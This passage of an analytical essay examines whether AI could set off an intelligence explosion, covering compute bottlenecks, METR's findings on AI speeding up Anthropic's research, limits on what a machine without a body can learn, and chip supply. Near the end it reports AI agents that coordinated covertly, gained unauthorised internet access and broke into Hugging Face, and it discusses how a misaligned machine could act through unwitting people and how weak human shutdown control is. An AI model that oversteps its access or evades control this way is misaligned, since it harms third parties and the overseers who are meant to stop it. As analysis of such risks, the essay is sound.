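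But doubling efficiency doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. The developer can use the same improvement to train a more capable leading model, and experiments that keep up with that model take as large a share of the chips as before. The developer could avoid this for a time by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and using every efficiency gain to run more copies and experiments. That would add more researchers without making them cleverer, so it would be only part of what Good had in mind.

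Davidson thinks the near-frontier argument implies a slowdown that hasn't happened. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were essential, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The lack of an apparent slowdown is good evidence that researchers can at least partly replace such experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the leading companies' staff also doubled or tripled each year for part of that time, which may have made up for the shortage. Measures of software progress are also too rough to rule out a modest slowdown.

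### Better researchers and better-chosen experiments

Davidson suggests that automated researchers with plenty of time to think would get more out of each experiment, because they would have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop unpromising runs early. They could also work on improvements that need few heavy experiments, such as better tools for a network that is already trained. He argues that a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion only if it blocked all these routes, since researchers would turn to whichever was least affected. Sceptics accept that researchers could choose experiments better, but expect the gains to run out while ideas keep getting harder to find.

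Davidson also thinks the ceilings taken from manufacturing are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that software would improve less than ten times faster if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on existing chips, and even thirty times seems rather low to him. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between about 0.83 and 1. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and his argument doesn't rule that out, since it relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers.

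His criticism of the use of manufacturing data is stronger. In the studies behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might also become cleverer and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The sample is tiny and the answers are opinions, but they give some idea of how much a headcount could miss.

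Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods than short ones. Davidson borrows the economist Chad Jones's explanation that a sudden increase in labour is hard to use until people have reorganised production around it. A factory might need years to do this. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for experiments to show whether the new arrangement worked.

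Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The production function partly supports this. With a thousand times the original labour, research is about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it is about 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite any bottleneck. A smaller explosion is presumably more likely and could still be very disruptive.

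### Experiments on the experimenters

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and seeing how many software improvements each group finds. They also want to test how well methods discovered in small training runs work in larger ones. The full version of that test needs a training run as large as those of the leading companies, so very few organisations could do it. One commenter on their post doubted that such tests would add much to existing machine-learning research and preferred to study what prevents AI systems from doing real research tasks.

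Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Replacing some human researchers with AI systems would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is easy to do but might reveal little. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and few managers could guess their own productivity precisely enough to distinguish the two. Large changes, including cuts, are much more informative. If a team kept all its researchers but had only a hundredth of its usual compute, its output would fall to about 2 per cent of normal if σ is 0.5 and about 30 per cent if σ is 2. But a short trial might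 overstate the bottleneck if the team needed time to find new ways of working.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run their own randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment as something they hoped AI companies would do. Studies of published research are a poor substitute. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors, and found that more compute was correlated with more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers at leading conferences on language processing and supports the conclusion in its title. Groups with many chips may also have better-known researchers, and citation counts don't measure how much an idea improves AI software.

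*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested more directly how well AI systems choose experiments. It gave AI systems and human experts eight new research problems, including choosing training data and training small models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed on average about 17 hours of computing to match what the best human attempts achieved in 40, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

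Among leading systems, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued on real research problems, it would have much the same effect as a rapid increase in compute for experiments. But the quality of the systems' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer systems reach a given score much sooner, but their scores at the end of the 40 hours haven't improved to match, as we would expect if each further improvement took a lot more compute.

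Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably favours the AI systems. Their multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another, and they caution that saving time on one chip is different from needing fewer chips at once. The problems were small enough for a single chip, so the result provides little evidence about whether well-chosen small experiments can show what will work in the largest models.

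## Are AI systems already speeding up their own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Employees using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. In September, Anthropic had announced that Claude, its family of language models, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development.

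The 26 per cent is a share of the work, the factor of 12 is how much faster people say they work, and the factor of two is how much faster the models improve. Only the last describes an acceleration in AI progress, and it is much smaller than a reader might expect from the other figures.

### Why writing most of the code may not help much

Suppose a researcher spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code and the other 60 choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI takes over nearly all the coding and does it ten times faster, the 40 hours become 4, and the same work takes 64 hours instead of 100. The researcher is then only 1.56 times as fast, even though AI writes almost all the code. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60 hours would remain.

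The effect on AI progress is even smaller, because research also needs compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third on labour and an elasticity of substitution of 1, making every researcher 1.56 times as productive speeds up software research by about 16 per cent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

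Commenting on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's post about what the eightfold figure implies, a reader described a case in which half of the original work was not coding and every result needed a fixed amount of coding and of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would mean either that AI had sped up the other work too, or that engineers were writing far more code for each result.

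Some of the extra code at Anthropic is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would presumably not have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

### What the companies measure

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the percentage conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

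The 26 per cent comes from a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August 2026, and none was at AL5.

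According to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each Claude did. The share at AL4 rose from 1 per cent in March to 3, 12, 14, 22 and then 26 per cent in August. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so Claude seems to be a reasonable judge by human standards. But one level separates collaborating from leading, so a slightly stricter or looser rating could change the 26 per cent a good deal.

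The index also gives little information about which tasks delay the others. Epoch AI, which devised the scale, separately mapped 62 tasks at leading AI companies. It judged that AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, but only helps people think when they choose what to work on or how to allocate compute.

Staff surveys measure the speed of work more directly, but they depend on people's judgement of their own productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model. The median respondent estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report the month before, because the sample was small, because of how the survey was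 framed, and because people find such questions hard to answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers METR surveyed elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and that an influential 2025 study found that AI made programmers less productive.

Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The results do show that Claude has become much better than people at one kind of research task, where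 someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the result.

Anthropic also tried a more open problem, how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each method closed. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

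Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had picked only moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

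OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, and it may still be small. Its growth shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers have adopted AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries. The company's newest models still have obvious weaknesses. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

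### Are the models improving faster?

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. METR had much better access to Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, when its researchers examined internal data, interviewed staff, and saw unreleased models' scores.

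Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining the results of many tests into a single score. According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also draws on its other evidence, is about 2, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

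Anthropic's own recent estimates were a little lower than METR's. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the report published with Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in the report for Haiku, a smaller model. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

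METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and those runs have kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have had to triple for overall progress to double.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, although it calls this a guess. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that if the guess is right, AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Employees who say they are 12 times as productive may be exaggerating, but they are not necessarily wildly wrong, because a twelvefold gain in labour speeds up research only 2.3-fold if labour has a weight of one-third, as in the coding example.

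The faster scores may have other explanations. When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One reason could be that Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has caught up, which would make 1.4 the better figure. Or the rivals' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to these tests, in which case 1.4 is too low. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had already suggested catching up as one explanation for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. Another was an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating. Todd doubted that the jump was the start of a feedback loop.

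Progress can also accelerate because people discover a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI's help probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research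 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks at one company, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Even so, the estimate is the best evidence available, and a real speed-up seems more likely than not.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

If AI made every researcher permanently twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI's own contribution keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or compute. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in finite time.) METR's result does not by itself establish a self-sustaining acceleration, because AI companies' staff and compute have also been growing.

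Their test follows one trip around the feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each of these terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The return to research is *r*, the same ratio of growth rates as before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

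They measure AI ability in ECI points. In past data, a 1 per cent increase in effective compute goes with about 0.065 more points, and they assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 per cent, to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

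They compare two Claude models to see how much a point adds in practice. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because the staff may have overestimated the gain and labour is only part of research effort. If labour is weighted at one-third, the same fourfold gain adds only about 3 per cent a point.

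Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough in September 2026, and Chan and colleagues agree. Both expect it to get stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points added about 16 per cent, just above the threshold.

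The threshold is uncertain too. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that all software improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from the 9 per cent they calculated to about 7 per cent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, given how much more compute OpenAI uses to run AI for its researchers, which would raise the threshold again. The test helps show what companies should measure, but its current result could easily be wrong.

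METR's later figures suggest a stronger loop. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain with the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling its productivity adds about 26 per cent to research effort. That would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer model scored at most about 1.6 points above Mythos 5. If labour were the whole of research effort, the gap could be up to five points.

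Even a loop that passes the test might do so only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is likely to help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times more efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole run. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

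An acceleration might not extend to work that no program can score. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in tasks that are easy to check is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might still discover something more widely useful, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but it could not tell whether the acceleration was a one-time jump or a growing feedback loop. The AI Futures Project estimated that if the doubled pace continues, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years, and possibly much more. Three months before METR's report, even its most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a pace as fast as the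 one METR found.

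## What could a machine without hands learn and achieve?

Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and experimental biology is one of them. A biologist who could only think would soon get stuck, because much of what biologists know came from growing cells and waiting to see what happened. An AI system that improved itself on existing chips might therefore become an extraordinary mathematician long before it became a competent biologist. It might also do a good deal in the world without a body, if people were willing to act on its instructions.

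### Quick answers and slow ones

AI systems can learn mathematics or programming from their own attempts, which a program checks. These attempts are a kind of *synthetic data*, training material that comes from an AI system rather than from people. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are, which is one reason to rely on synthetic data.

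How much a machine without hands can learn from its own work depends on how well it can check that work. A system that trained on its own unchecked guesses about chemistry would learn nothing new about chemicals. In formal mathematics, a program can verify a proof line by line and is very rarely wrong. Tests of computer code are nearly as quick but less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still contain an error.

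The table gives rough waiting times. The biology times fall within ranges given in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology. The short waits at the top are only illustrative.

| Work | Check | Wait for a result | Successive rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program verifies the proof | 1 minute | About 500,000 |
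| Programming | A computer runs the tests | 10 minutes | About 50,000 |
| AI research, small test | Researchers train a small network | 1 day | 365 |
| AI research, full size | Researchers train a leading system | 3 months | 4 |
| Cell biology | Cells grow or chemicals react | 1 week | 52 |
| Animal experiments | Animals respond to a treatment | 6 months | 2 |
| Human trials | Patients respond to a treatment | 3 years | Less than 1 |

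The last column shows how often one result can guide the next attempt. A laboratory can run a thousand animal experiments at once, but it can learn from the results and try again only twice a year. Full-sized training runs are almost as slow as work with animals, which is one reason it matters whether small runs can replace them.

Skill in the quick fields probably helps with the slow ones up to a point. A system that has learned from proofs and programs may become better at analysing data, finding flaws in an argument or planning an experiment, all of which a biologist needs. But it would not learn from proofs and programs whether a particular compound damages the liver. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how far this training method extends, but they cite no measurement of it. They think AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before they are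 superhuman in general.

Better use of data from old experiments could narrow the gap. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did much better than decades of carefully designed physical models, and Amodei offers it as a proof of principle. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and many questions in biology have no comparable data.

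### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently capable mind would need very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people have an average IQ of 140 by our standards, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, sending one binary digit a second. After about seven weeks, people have four million digits, which turn out to be a picture from a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. By the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

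The humans in the story stand for an AI system, and the aliens who sent the pictures stand for us. The aliens think far more slowly than the humans and don't realize how much they have revealed. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it saw the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky's reasoning is partly about information. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, so 20 answers are enough to pick one out of a million, and 40 to pick one out of a trillion. A single webcam frame contains millions of binary digits. He is right that this limit is far above anything people achieve, but reaching it would require every digit to answer a new and relevant question.

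A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that most of the digits in video or image data add little information. Once 20 frames have shown an apple falling with constant acceleration, frame 21 adds very little. A photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is nearly useless, however many pixels it has.

Many theories also fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on all objects, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory that masses attract one another requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, which is a lot to assume from a short video. A video of two apples falling side by side is slight evidence against this theory, because the apples do not visibly move towards each other.

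Apples do attract each other, but only very weakly. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but a webcam could not detect either movement. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to get. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found with telescopes over a very long period.

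titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. No amount of intelligence could have found general relativity in them, since the software that made them used neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, which is more defensible than the version titotal attacks. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry before Einstein used it, so a machine might well think of the theory early. But it would have little reason to believe the theory, and an engineer can't rely on a hypothesis that is only under consideration. A better mind could probably come up with better hypotheses and choose the experiment that distinguishes between them, so it would need fewer experiments, though rarely none.

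A real AI system would also start with far more than three frames, as titotal accepts, because it could read the scientific literature. The literature may contain a lot of knowledge that nobody has yet put to use. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it came from, but took another 25 years to see its use. In particle physics, by contrast, he says researchers have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

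A machine that knows the right theory may still need experiments. In a *chaotic* system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold every five days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately then extends the forecast by five days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by only thirty. More computing power does not extend the forecast once measurement error is what limits it.

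A drug designer doesn't need to predict the path of every molecule, so chaos rules out less than it might seem to. The usual difficulty in biology is that nobody knows the system well enough to simulate it. Amodei recalls that the protein data he collected as a researcher often did not show which types of cell, or which part of the cell, the proteins came from. A machine could learn more from such data than he did, but someone would eventually have to take better measurements.

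### What more intelligence is worth

Economists use the term *marginal return* for what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that could limit its value:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, people take time to reply, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
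- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments prevent or delay many things that would work technically.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the energy that a calculation requires.

Most of these limits loosen over time. AI might develop a cell test that replaces an animal test, or a way to run clinical trials with less paperwork. Amodei therefore expects AI to face severe bottlenecks at first and to gradually get around more of them, except for the laws of physics.

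He predicts that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique like CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he says that a few researchers make many of these discoveries, that they often could have been made years earlier, and that many came from small projects nobody thought promising.

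These are reasonable but not conclusive signs that talent matters. Researchers who have made one great discovery tend to get better laboratories and more assistants. And once somebody has shown what to look for, it is easy to say that the discovery could have come earlier.

Amodei thinks physical work imposes a fixed delay on progress, because experiments and new equipment take time and researchers must repeat the cycle some minimum number of times. He is therefore very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in five to ten, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace.

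Suppose a project needs ten rounds of animal experiments, each taking six months of experiment and six months of thought, so that it takes ten years in all. Instant thought would cut this to five years, and also choosing the experiments well enough to need only four rounds would cut it to two. Getting below two years would require quicker experiments or even fewer rounds. But a hundred such projects could run at the same time and finish in two years, provided there were enough laboratories and people to run them.

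Clinical trials could get shorter in a similar way. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial. The number of patients needed in a standard trial falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works ten times better needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But cleverer drug design would not make patients respond faster, and a trial of a drug against ageing might take decades unless researchers found an early sign that it worked.

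Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter asks how anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, when AI would put more intellectual work into them than civilisation has ever put into any subject. This is a fair challenge to most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists, but workarounds might not be quick to find, and finding them might itself take experiments. Amodei also mentions the opposite worry, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias, that data and social obstacles might leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add.

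None of this rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably be used to create still more powerful AI and will keep getting smarter quickly. He expects the effect on science outside AI to be smaller than people might imagine, because a lack of intelligence would no longer be what limits science.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that predictions about AI's effects on the world should focus on its power rather than its intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. A highly intelligent person can have little of it, for example in prison.

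They think a "normal" technology can have very large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They expect AI's effects to depend on how people adopt it. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the essay, people and organisations will keep most of the control, and directing AI will become a growing share of people's work. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so there are many opportunities to intervene after its development. On this view, an intelligence explosion could happen inside a data centre and change very little outside it until people put the results to use.

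Experience so far gives them some support. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in a set of slides that lawyers do not spend all day answering bar exam questions. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently looked easy to automate. Both examples involve AI systems that can do only part of a job, so they are weaker evidence about systems that could do all of it.

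In a podcast episode described by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gives two reasons to doubt forecasts of an AI catastrophe. He thinks that current AI systems are not on track to reach general intelligence, and that even capable systems would gain real power only through choices made by people and institutions. Someone could reject his forecast about general intelligence and still accept his argument about power.

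*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from slow adoption. The effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, as those of earlier technologies did, but that does not show that AI will keep following the same pattern. Adoption is slow partly because people need time to learn a tool and reorganise their work around it. A system that could do the reorganising might remove some of that delay.

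Another difficulty is that people may hand over power because the machine's advice is good. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple. Cook would still have the authority to refuse. But an executive who regularly overruled better advice would probably lose money, and one who always accepted it would have given up most of the control that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep.

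AI systems can also gain some power that nobody chose to give them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on computer-security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. This all happened inside computers and is far from controlling a factory, but it shows that skill at one intellectual task, finding weaknesses in software, can increase a system's power without a human deciding to deploy it for that purpose.

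### Acting through other people

A chief executive or the head of a laboratory can affect the physical world by giving instructions, without assembling products or handling test tubes. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system without a body that can do any job a person could do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing people and experiments. He compares it to a senior biologist who tells graduate students which experiments to run.

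The simplest way for a machine to act through people is to give them advice, as Good's machine would when it told them how to keep it under control. Advice gives the machine no direct control, but people who trust the machine may follow its advice closely. A machine with access to a bank account could also hire workers and buy goods, and a chemical supplier might not know or care whether a person placed the order. A remotely operated laboratory needs even fewer people, because the machine can send commands directly to the equipment. Someone still has to load samples and make repairs, but that person does not need to understand the experiment.

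*That Alien Message* ends with an extreme case, in which the humans gain access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and steal some money. They then tell an alien a plausible story and pay him to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which build better ones. All of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

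The story is right that one helper who doesn't know the plan can be enough for a physical step. It is much less convincing about how many steps would be needed. The humans practise in a simulation and their first mixture works, whereas Amodei expects that real experiments would have to be repeated because some facts can't be deduced. If the first mixture had failed, the humans would have had to find out why and arrange another delivery, and each attempt would have given the aliens another chance to notice.

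People also work at human speed, and their number is limited. Giving ten million automated biologists one human assistant each would take ten million people, many of them with laboratory training. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time after AI surpasses them at intellectual work. If so, demand for skilled manual work might rise sharply while demand for human intellectual work fell.

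A machine that acted through people would also depend on them to keep it running. If one in twenty of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, half would still work after about 13 years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, since power stations need fuel, operators and repairs. The cooling system and the network would also need maintenance.

That dependence gives people some control, but less than it seems. A city depends completely on the engineers who supply its water, but they do not govern the city. To use their position, the people who maintain an AI system would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do and accept the losses. A technician who replaces a faulty chip may not know what the system is doing, and the company that owns the system may be earning too much from it to switch it off.

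Still, a machine whose goals conflicted with people's could not safely do without humans until robots could take over maintenance. Until then, it would also have to wait for people to supply any additional chips and electricity.

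## How fast can people supply more chips and electricity?

A machine's wait for more hardware would depend on the slowest steps in a long supply chain. An AI chip passes through factories in several countries before it reaches a data centre, which needs a power connection that can take longer to arrange than the chip takes to make. AI already helps with design at the start of this chain, but people still build the factories, data centres and power lines.

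### From a design to a working chip

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to others. They rarely publish how long a design takes, but Nvidia's release dates give a rough idea. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The next generation, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. A new generation has come out about every two years, but each design may take longer than that because engineers can start on the next chip before they finish the last.

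The manufacturer is nearly always TSMC, a Taiwanese company. It builds up the circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print patterns smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Building and testing one takes 22 weeks, and The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is trying to cut this to 15 or 16.

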